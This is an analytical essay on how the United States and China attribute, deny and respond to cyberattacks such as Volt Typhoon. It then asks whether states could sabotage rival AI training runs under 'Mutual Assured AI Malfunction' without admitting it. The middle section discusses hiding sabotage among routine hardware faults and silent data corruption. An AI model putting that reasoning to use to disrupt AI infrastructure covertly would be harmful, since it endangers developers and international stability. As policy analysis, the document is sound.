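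## The public record of cyber attribution by the United States and China

Hackers may never leave their own country, so investigators tracing a hack rarely have someone to question, as European police do when they catch an arsonist. The United States and China have still accused each other of hacking for years. Each now says the other has prepared to sabotage its infrastructure, and neither has publicly admitted doing so.

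### How a government names a hacker

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes attribution as finding out who, "or what", is responsible for an incident. Investigators may find the computer that launched an attack without knowing who was using it, or identify the user without knowing who gave the orders.

Technical analysts attribute a cyberattack by comparing its malware with older samples, tracing the servers the malware contacted, and looking for the attackers' habits, such as working hours that fit one time zone. Capable hackers can hide or fake many of these clues. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) describes QTRouter, which Chinese state hackers allegedly used to route attacks through infected devices around the world, making the attacks seem to come from other countries or even from somebody near the victim.

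Intelligence agencies may supply missing evidence from intercepted messages, informants or access to the hackers' own computers. Leaders then decide whether to tell the public. Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe this as a highly complex process with many trade-offs. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, says that public attribution serves different functions in the short, medium and long term. For example, a warning may help companies expel the hackers within a week, while accusations repeated over a decade may help establish what governments consider unacceptable.

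Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that governments accuse others through political, technical, criminal and sanctions channels, and that the channels they choose vary by country and over time. The United States has used all four against China.

| Form | What the government needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory | Enough detail to help companies find the hackers | A February 2024 warning about Volt Typhoon |
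| Indictment | A grand jury's agreement that there is probable cause | Five Chinese military officers, May 2014 |
| Court-authorized seizure | A judge's approval | Internet domains used by QTRouter, August 2026 |
| Sanctions | An official decision, which can rely on secret evidence | Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, January 2025 |
| Joint statement | Wording that other governments will accept | The hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers, July 2021 |

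Governments that make a joint accusation don't always accuse the same party. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for the Microsoft Exchange attacks, but the European Union said only that the hackers had operated from Chinese territory.

### Why they hold evidence back

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures, which was preparing to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month. It cited similarities to earlier malware but said it could not publish all its evidence because it had to protect its sources. Some security researchers suspected a former employee instead. North Korea denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation.

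In January 2015 the FBI's director revealed that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Korea used. The *New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If so, officials had excellent evidence, but publishing it would have helped North Korea find the American spying in its networks.

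Officials therefore often ask the public to trust a conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* argues that publishing more detail leaves less room for alternative explanations and lets other governments, journalists and security experts check the reasoning. An attacker's denial is most useful when officials cannot safely publish that detail.

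However, publishing evidence doesn't guarantee a political reaction. Egloff and Smeets note that its effects come from people collectively recognizing the exposure and politicians making an issue of it. A security company's report may contain better evidence than a president's speech but put much less pressure on anyone to respond.

### What Washington says about its own operations

American officials are far less open about their own hacking. When China accused the NSA in October 2025 of attacking its national time center, an NSA official told reporters that the agency "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations". The US Embassy responded by complaining about Chinese hackers.

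These replies fit the pattern Brown and Fazal describe in *#SorryNotSorry*. Brown and Fazal criticize earlier research on cyber operations for treating claiming credit as a yes-or-no choice. A state that deliberately remains a suspect can make its rivals take its abilities seriously without confirming that it carried out a particular attack. Stuxnet, for example, probably did more for America's reputation as a cyber power than officially announcing a lesser operation would have.

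The United States has made some exceptions.

- In 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter publicly discussed cyberattacks on the Islamic State.
- In 2020 President Trump confirmed that he had authorized an attack two years earlier on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online.
- In 2022 the head of US Cyber Command said it had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine.
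- In January 2026, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Trump attributed a blackout in Caracas to "a certain expertise that we have".

In the first and last cases, American forces were already openly attacking the target. The 2020 admission came late, and the 2022 one gave no details. None of the admissions concerned sabotage in China, and they don't show that admitting to such sabotage would be safe.

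Washington is more open when it can present an operation as police work. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized domains used by QTRouter and QScan, a related tool that searched for vulnerable devices. The Chinese company Nanjing Xinjiuwei ran both. According to Greig, American officials said that China's Ministry of State Security and its military were the main users, and that the victims included the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA. The FBI needed a judge's permission and had to set out its case in an affidavit, so the public learned far more about this operation than it usually does about Cyber Command's.

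Uren (2026) thinks such seizures are worthwhile but doesn't expect Beijing to give up networks of infected devices, which are too useful to it. The seizures were possible because the hackers had hard-coded domain names into both tools, a weakness they can presumably avoid next time.

### What Beijing says

China used to answer most accusations with little more than a denial. In 2013, the American security firm Mandiant published a report tracing years of hacking to a military unit in Shanghai. The Chinese defense ministry called the report unprofessional and denied that the military had ever supported hacking.

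A denial can also help an attacker back down. In September 2015, after the Obama administration had threatened sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed that China would not support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. He could promise this without admitting that China had ever done it. Some security firms saw fewer such intrusions over the next year, although a reorganization of the Chinese military may also have contributed.

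Recent Chinese statements often attack the accusation without quite denying the act. Asked about the August 2026 seizures, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposes hacking and that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, does not quote him denying that the hackers were connected to the Chinese government. In November, the Chinese embassy in The Hague similarly called the accusations in a Dutch report "groundless" and described China as a major victim of cyberattacks (*China expresses strong opposition to Dutch report alleging Chinese cyberattacks*, *Global Times*, 2026).

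China has also begun to accuse the United States in much more detail. In 2022 it accused the NSA of stealing information from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, and in 2023 it blamed American hackers for breaking into earthquake sensors. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over attacks on the Asian Winter Games. The listing copied the American practice of charging named foreign officers who will probably never stand trial.

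The accusation about the time center is the most relevant to sabotage. The center distributes China's standard time to power companies, banks, telecommunications networks and the military. The Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025) reports the Ministry of State Security's claim that the NSA used flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from staff in 2022. The ministry also accused the NSA of using 42 kinds of cyberweapon against the center's networks in 2023 and 2024 and trying to enter a key timing system. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reports that the ministry believed the NSA wanted to be able to "disable and sabotage" that system, a ground-based backup to satellite timing.

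The ministry published no evidence in its announcement, but China's national computer emergency response team released a technical analysis. The Record reported that no allied government or private security firm had backed the claim. This lack of support is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than it seems, because China has few allies with the expertise to check such a claim, and Western security firms would have little access to the center's computers. The NSA could well have wanted to disrupt a system that the Chinese military relies on, but a plausible motive doesn't prove that it tried.

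In August 2026 Lin complained that the United States had never responded to the accusation, although it had responded by refusing to confirm or deny it. In the same *Global Times* report, an unnamed expert blamed a group called NightEagle, which the expert traced to the United States, for repeated intrusions into Chinese AI companies and other high-tech firms. The expert said the group mainly aimed to steal information, not to commit sabotage.

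### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that entered American infrastructure networks. They mostly used the administrative tools already on their victims' computers, because new malware would have been easier to notice. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* lists communications, energy, transportation, shipping, manufacturing and government among the sectors they entered. They remained inside part of the US electric grid for 300 days in 2023.

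American officials concluded that the hackers were helping China prepare to shut down utilities during a conflict, most likely over Taiwan, a kind of preparation called pre-positioning. A small water or power company has few secrets worth years of effort, but shutting it down can disrupt the civilians and military bases that depend on it.

The operation had to be clandestine as well as covert, because utilities that found the intruders could remove them. Exposure therefore damaged the operation whether or not China admitted responsibility.

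| Date | What happened on the American side | What China said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies expose the group | The report is disinformation |
| January–February 2024 | The FBI removes the group's malware from hundreds of US routers; agencies warn that some access has lasted at least five years | China has no connection to the group |
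| April 2024 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken raises the intrusions in Beijing | Volt Typhoon is a criminal gang that no state sponsors |
| July–October 2024 | Officials continue to warn about the group | US agencies invented the threat to win money and powers from Congress |
| December 2024 | Officials object in private at a meeting in Geneva | Remarks that the Americans take as an admission |
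| April 2025 | The press reveals the Geneva meeting | The United States is smearing China |

American officials were fairly careful in their public language. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, first said that the intrusions violated the United Nations' framework for responsible behavior online, then retreated to saying that they "contravened" it, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*.

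### The meeting in Geneva

Fick led the American delegation at the half-day meeting in Geneva. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) reported that the Americans told the Chinese delegation that pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was dangerous and that the United States would view it as an act of war. They also wanted to express doubt that Xi and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

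Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions were a result of American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible, but most of the Americans present took the comments as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. They were startled because Chinese officials had always denied the campaign.

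The American doubts about whether Xi knew of the intrusions resemble Khrushchev's offer in 1960 to believe that Eisenhower had known nothing about the U-2 flight. Wang could have promised to look into the matter or blamed overzealous officers. Instead, if the Americans understood him correctly, he gave a political reason for the intrusions, which implied that they were deliberate policy.

The evidence for this admission is limited. It comes from current and former American officials who spoke anonymously, and one former official called Wang's remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Wang may only have meant that American policy on Taiwan was damaging relations in general. Dakota Cary, a China expert at the security firm SentinelOne, told the *Journal* that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge the hacking only on instructions from the top. If Wang did acknowledge it, that makes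 a deliberate signal more plausible, but it doesn't help establish what he meant.

If the Americans were right, China was denying the operation in public while using it as a threat in private. In Carson's theory of secret wars, governments also communicate privately, but they do it to reassure each other that a conflict will stay limited, whereas the message in Geneva was meant to frighten the Americans. The public denial still helped China, because an open threat to cut off American water and power would have been very hard for any president to ignore and would have embarrassed Beijing in front of other countries.

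This arrangement continued after the *Journal*'s story. The Chinese embassy did not answer specific questions about the meeting and accused the United States of spreading disinformation about "so-called hacking threats". The State Department did not comment on the meeting. Washington had named China as responsible almost two years earlier, so a secondhand report of an ambiguous remark added little pressure to act.

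### Saving face in the Gulf

Targets also choose their words to make restraint easier. In *Saving face in the cyberspace*, Abramson and Baram ask how states respond when a cyber intrusion becomes too visible to ignore. They apply image repair theories to the public statements of authoritarian Gulf states. These theories describe how organizations protect their reputations after a scandal, for example by playing down the harm, praising their own response or attacking their accusers.

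In 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. A previously unknown group claimed responsibility. American officials suspected Iran, which denied involvement. Aramco stressed that oil production had continued and that it had restored its main network within days. The Saudi interior ministry later said that the attackers had worked from several countries but did not name them. The government thus made the attack look like a failure, which gave it less reason to retaliate.

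This technique doesn't require the attacker to stay silent, although an official boast from Tehran would have made it harder to use. It also depends on what the attack damaged. Because the malware had hit office computers and not the pumps, Aramco could say that the oil was still flowing.

### Denial or limited damage

Targets have seldom answered a cyberattack with military force. The Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines* observes this in the Middle East, where states have also fought each other by other means. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, working with a dataset of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, concluded that such operations had not led to escalation.

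But slightly more than half of those operations were espionage, and about a third were short-lived disruptions. Only about 35, the ones most like sabotage, were meant to do more lasting harm to the target's systems. Even if none of the 35 led to a military response, that record would be compatible with a true rate of roughly one response for every 12 such attacks, or about 8 percent. At that rate, the probability of seeing no military response in 35 independent cases would be (1 − 0.08)³⁵, or about 5 percent. The chance of a military response could be higher for an attack more destructive than any in the data.

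Researchers can learn even less about denial from the record, because states almost never claim a cyberattack on a rival, so there are hardly any claimed attacks to compare with the unclaimed ones. They can only look at whether the target's reaction changes when the attacker's denial stays the same.

At the Geneva meeting, the Americans also raised Salt Typhoon, in which hackers working for the Ministry of State Security broke into US telephone companies and spied on senior officials and presidential campaigns. But they spent most of their time on Volt Typhoon. According to the *Journal*, they regarded Salt Typhoon as closer to the espionage that the United States itself conducts, even though it was a historic counterintelligence failure. China denied both campaigns, so the denial can't explain why Volt Typhoon, which threatened physical damage, alarmed the Americans more.

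Damage isn't the whole explanation either. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. Russia denied responsibility. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia, and the United States imposed sanctions, but neither country used force. Nobody is known to have died in the attack, much of the damage outside Ukraine was probably unintended, and Russia has nuclear weapons.

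In May 2019, by contrast, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, after stopping a cyberattack that apparently did no serious damage. Israel was already exchanging heavy fire with Hamas that weekend, so another air strike added little risk. The two cases suggest that when a state decides whether to retaliate, the risk of doing so can matter more than the damage it suffered or the attacker's denial.

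Volt Typhoon has not caused a blackout or poisoned a reservoir, and China could retaliate in kind for an American strike. Those facts are enough to explain why the United States has not used force. It has responded by removing malware, imposing sanctions and seizing domains. In 2025, Trump administration officials said the Pentagon would carry out more offensive cyber operations against China.

*The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026) concludes that American efforts to deter Chinese cyberattacks have not changed China's behavior, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing its capacity. It recommends more takedowns and heavier economic penalties. Washington could impose such penalties without an admission from Beijing, as it did when sanctioning Integrity Technology Group.

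## Scenario analysis: which attacks on an AI program could go unacknowledged

A state might want to disable a rival's AI program as well as its power and water companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built AI that far surpassed humans at nearly every mental task. A rival that kept control of such a system might dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. Hendrycks et al. call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

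*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses the same idea as a "threat of sabotage" regime and agrees that it may come about by default. It cites as precedents the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The attacks on Iran and North Korea are closer to the sabotage envisaged under MAIM, because the Allies were already at war with Germany and could not have preserved peace by hiding their part.

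Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder. A state starts with espionage and may move up to covert sabotage, then to overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. Above those come kinetic attacks (physical strikes with weapons such as missiles) and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for having a ladder. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker can find out whether a small attack is enough. Hidden sabotage serves neither purpose well. A target that blames a faulty chip doesn't know that anybody wants it to back down, and the attacker may not know whether its sabotage or a faulty chip delayed the project.

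### What a training run is

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. In a training run, thousands of these computers turn a huge collection of text and other data into an AI model, which consists largely of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The computers process the data in batches, adjusting the numbers after each batch so that the model performs slightly better. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a complete run can occupy a cluster of computers for months.

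The chips usually work in step, each waiting for results from the others, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Engineers therefore regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and go back to the latest one after a fault.

### Why a failed run proves little

Faults are routine. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a run on 6,144 chips that had to recover from interruptions 103 times in 20.2 days, about five times a day, excluding 1.7 days the cluster spent on other work. Some of the company's troubles would have looked suspicious to anyone expecting sabotage. Several power failures disabled its entire fleet. Individual machines also crashed without warning, and the company attributed most of those crashes to power faults too. Another run crashed because login credentials expired partway through.

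Other developers have had similar experiences. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. It also cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, plus 5,948 implicit ones, which engineers had to infer from odd behavior in training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of that size at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes.

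These figures also suggest that an attacker could hide only limited damage among ordinary faults. If faults are independent and average 103 in 20 days, the total would typically vary by about √103, or 10, between runs of that length, so ten extra faults wouldn't stand out. But Reflection AI estimates that a typical restart takes about an hour, so ten extra faults would delay the run by only ten hours, or 2 percent. Doubling the number of faults would delay it by more than four days, and engineers could hardly miss that. Real faults often come in clusters, so an attacker could hide somewhat more damage than this calculation suggests.

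Engineers also explain most of the faults they see. Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 chips and left only 7 with an unknown cause. But identifying the failed part doesn't always reveal why it failed. An engineer who traces a crash to bad memory will normally replace the machine and restart the run rather than report the crash to an intelligence agency.

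A run can also finish on time and produce a disappointing model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) attributes many training problems to the model's design, the data or the settings. Hardware can also cause them, because a chip sometimes gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Such errors may stay hidden while making the final model worse, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two during Gemini training. They can also be hard to trace. At Meta, 37 interruptions involving numerical errors came from seven machines, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, the error affected 32 numbers out of two trillion.

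Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which gives saboteurs cover. But they also report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. A developer that uses ten times as much computing power and gets no improvement will want to know why, so a large shortfall is harder to pass off as chance than a small one. Investigators may also uncover the sabotage later by going back to saved checkpoints and repeating parts of the training, though perhaps only after it has done its damage, as happened with Stuxnet.

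The ambiguity can also produce false accusations. A government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for a bad batch of chips, and a company that has wasted a billion dollars might blame foreign saboteurs rather than admit its own mistakes to investors. Outsiders would have trouble checking either claim without access to the company's records.

### Three secrets

An attacker may want to hide that an incident happened, that it was deliberate, or who caused it. How much the attacker can hide depends on what outsiders and the target's engineers can observe.

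| Rung | What the target's engineers would notice | What outsiders could see | Who could credibly name an attacker | What the attacker could say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Perhaps nothing, perhaps traces of an intruder | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | Intelligence agencies or security firms | Nothing, or a denial if someone accuses it |
| Covert sabotage | Extra faults, or a worse model than they expected | At most a late or mediocre product | Hardly anyone until engineers find tampering, then the target's government | Nothing at first; later a denial, "no comment" or a claim |
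| Overt cyberattack | A sudden shutdown or loss of data, with signs of intrusion | An outage, if the site has outside customers | The target's government, perhaps with support from allies and security firms | A denial, "no comment" or a claim |
| Kinetic strike | Wrecked buildings and machines | Smoke, debris and satellite images | Several governments, and independent investigators who can identify the weapon | A claim, "no comment" or a denial that few may believe |
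| Wider hostilities | Damage far beyond the AI project | Open conflict | Almost anyone | A claim for the campaign, but perhaps silence about particular attacks |

The three secrets are lost at different points on the ladder.

| Rung | That anything happened | That somebody did it on purpose | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Can stay secret for years | Lost if the target finds the intruder | Often stays uncertain |
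| Covert sabotage | Engineers may see a fault that outsiders never hear about | Can stay secret while the fault looks like an accident | Safe while the fault looks like an accident, and perhaps afterwards |
| Overt cyberattack | Lost to the target, and often to its customers | Lost | Uncertain at first |
| Kinetic strike | Lost | Lost, though people may dispute what the attacker was aiming at | Usually lost, unless there are several plausible culprits |
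| Wider hostilities | Lost | Lost | Lost, except for some individual attacks |

Covert sabotage depends mainly on hiding that the failure was deliberate. If engineers know a training run failed but blame the hardware, the attacker is still safe. Once they find proof of tampering, the attacker may already be close to implausible deniability, because few states have both the skill and a reason to wreck a rival's most advanced AI project. The obvious suspect may still be innocent. An employee who fears the technology could also damage a training run, as could a criminal gang or another country hoping to set the two rivals against each other.

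The attacker can also reveal one of these secrets privately. If it wants the target to abandon the project, it might hint at its role in a closed meeting, as the Americans thought China had done in Geneva about Volt Typhoon. The public would still know only that an AI model was late.

### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

A missile strike on a data center is much harder to explain away, because the attacker can only deny that the missile was its own.

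Iran carried out such strikes in 2026 and claimed several of them. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, disrupting banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers had chosen the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon was less specific, reporting a drone strike "in close proximity to one of our facilities" (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

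The Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies on March 31. On April 2 they said they had struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain and an Oracle one in Dubai (IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). They called the Bahrain strike retaliation for assassinations of Iranians (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). In July they claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

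The targets said less about the attacks than the attacker did. Dubai's government first dismissed the Oracle claim as "fake news". A day later it said debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of the Oracle building, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reported that Bahrain's interior ministry blamed a fire at a company's facility on "Iranian aggression" but did not name the company. After Iran made a further claim, that it had destroyed the Bahrain center, w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reported no confirmation on Amazon's public status page.

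Gulf governments said little about the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers, perhaps because they want foreign companies to build AI data centers in their countries. But customers can tell when a service has stopped working. The damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). That week, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost their data permanently.

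These strikes are good evidence that an attack on a working data center is hard to hide. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would admit it. Iran was already in an open war, and its stated aims were to punish American companies and investigate their military role, not to slow down a training run. It also had reason to exaggerate its success. The dispute over debris also shows that the attacker's aim can be unclear even when everyone knows whose weapons were in the air. A state that regretted hitting a data center could say it had been aiming at something else.

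Iran came closer to MAIM when it released a video threatening Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. Kahn reports that the campus would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. The threat had to be public to frighten investors.

### Whether sabotage can stay hidden

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather states improved their cyberattacks than resorted to missiles. They argue that some cyberattacks leave few signs and could "severely disrupt destabilizing AI projects with minimal diplomatic fallout". This is plausible while the target thinks it has had an accident. But severe disruption makes engineers investigate, so the sabotage most likely to pass as bad luck is the kind that achieves little. An attacker might get around this by making the model worse without interrupting the training run, but might then struggle to tell whether the attack had succeeded.

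There is also some tension within the proposal, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly, but covert sabotage works only if the target misreads it. One could reply that rivals need to know about the general threat but not about each operation. That would be enough to deter, but it would also lead every developer to suspect its rivals whenever a run failed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

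In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that covert sabotage will remain feasible, because governments and companies will protect AI better as it becomes more important. Defenders may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software, and monitor their facilities much more closely. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stop working, a state can enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. It might then attack the wrong data center because its rival has hidden the most advanced project somewhere else. Even if covert sabotage remains possible, a government that thinks its survival is at stake may turn to missiles if it doubts that sabotage will do enough damage.

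Some of the necessary monitoring already exists, although engineers built it to catch breakdowns. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's diagnostic tool by causing about 1,500 failures, and it picked out the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Skilled sabotage would be harder to detect than a test failure that freezes the whole job. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that nobody yet knows whether AI will help hackers more than it helps defenders.

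Three researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry instead about attribution. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) suggests that AI may make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence, either because the attack itself is hard to trace or because AI-generated disinformation obscures who was behind it. With better monitoring, a company would know that somebody had tampered with its training run, but false trails could still keep its government from proving who did it. The attacker could then no longer pass the sabotage off as an accident, but would keep plausible deniability.

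A missile strike would seldom leave that much doubt. Generous and colleagues also note that it's unclear where states would draw red lines over AI, or how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be.

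## Scenario analysis: whether non-acknowledgment would restrain a rival in an AI race

Suppose a state cripples its rival's leading AI project and won't admit it, although the evidence is public. No such case is known. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers differ because they happened during an open war and Iran claimed several of them. To predict how the rival would respond, we have to extend evidence about oil tankers, reactors and hacked utilities to a technology that its owners may value far more.

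A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival, as MAIM assumes, may think sabotage is worth the risk. If the target considers the technology just as decisive, it has a strong reason to retaliate to protect its project.

But the target has less at stake than the attacker, which fears that its rival will dominate it. A target that has lost a few months of training is roughly where it was a few months earlier, and nobody dominates it yet. It has nearly as much at stake if it expects the attacker to use the delay to get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that preventive war is particularly plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others. A target deciding whether to retaliate faces the same problem, because the attacker can't credibly make that promise either.

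The size of the lead also matters. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. A country with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a one-month delay, but not after an eight-month delay. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a small lead to become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research by themselves, and at that stage losing even one month might be alarming.

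### The five mechanisms

| Mechanism | What silence could do after an attack on an AI project | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Little for officials who have seen proof of tampering, more for a public that can't check it | Survey experiments, extended by analogy |
| Reputation | Let leaders treat the loss as a crime or a technical setback | Theory, and cases such as Saudi Aramco |
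| Insult | Spare the target a boast, though not the loss of a prestigious project | Theory, with weak survey support |
| Signal of limits | Little, if the attacker still fears the project | MAIM's own logic |
| Third-party cover | Make it harder for the target to recruit allies | The 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia, and experiments on blame |

Third-party cover could be the most useful of these at first. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. While that lasts, an admitted attack would probably win the target considerable sympathy. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift as officials grasp the danger, until states can easily justify such sabotage at home and abroad. If they are right, the attacker could then defend its actions openly and would gain less by keeping quiet.

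A government that wanted to play down the attack would also need a company's help. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat the observation that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A president can describe a ruined training run as a hardware problem only if the developer, its suppliers and its staff don't contradict that account.

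### The arithmetic with a high stake

As before, leaders retaliate when publicity pressure plus the strategic stake exceeds the drawbacks. The pressure is still 2 if the sabotage is known only in private, 5 after newspaper reports and 9 after a claim of responsibility. But retaliating against a nuclear-armed rival is far more dangerous, so suppose the drawbacks rise from 6 to 20.

| What the target has lost | Stake | Governments know privately | Newspapers report it | The attacker claims it |
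|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month, but not its lead | 8 | 10: no retaliation | 13: no retaliation | 17: no retaliation |
| Its lead, which it can recover | 13 | 15: no retaliation | 18: no retaliation | 22: retaliation |
| Probably the race | 25 | 27: retaliation | 30: retaliation | 34: retaliation |

Once the story is in the newspapers, the attacker's silence changes the target's decision only if the stake is above 11 and no higher than 15. At 11 or below, fear of war restrains the target even if the attacker boasts. Above 15, the target retaliates whatever the attacker says. Silence therefore matters when the reasons for and against retaliating are almost evenly balanced, which can happen even when the stake is high.

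The range is 4 points wide because a claim adds 4 points to the pressure that newspapers have already created. That figure may be too high, since a denial barely reduced support for retaliation in the tanker experiment with overwhelming evidence. If a claim added only 1 point, silence would matter only for stakes above 14 and no higher than 15.

These calculations hold the stake constant, but silence might also lower it by making another attack seem less likely. Suppose the target initially sees a 60 percent chance that the attack is the start of a campaign. It thinks 90 percent of states planning a campaign would stay silent, along with 95 percent of states planning a single attack. After the attacker says nothing, the chance of a campaign is

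0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 59 percent.

So silence has hardly reassured the rival. The attacker could reassure it more by pausing its own most advanced project. A state campaigning to win the race could easily stay silent, but it would rarely pause, because that would give up the advantage it attacked to gain. If only 10 percent of campaigners would pause, compared with 60 percent of states planning a single attack, a pause would lower the rival's estimate of the chance of a campaign from 60 to 20 percent. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact size.

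### When silence would help

Silence is most likely to restrain retaliation after an attack that destroys no buildings, kills nobody and causes a delay the target can make up. The target's leaders must also want to avoid retaliating. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated in response to Chinese threats of sabotage might look weak, as if giving in to blackmail. If China had sabotaged a project without claiming responsibility, the president could slow the work for "safety reasons" and deny that China had anything to do with the decision. Assad had a similar option after Israel bombed his reactor, although he had more to hide.

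A state can make it easier to hold back from retaliating by preparing before an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people in all areas. A developer with spare computers and well-protected copies of its work loses less in an attack, so its government has less reason to retaliate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

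Resilience also makes sabotage less effective, which is a problem for MAIM because it relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Keeping projects vulnerable may discourage a race, but an attack would then do more damage, and the target may find it harder to hold back from retaliating.

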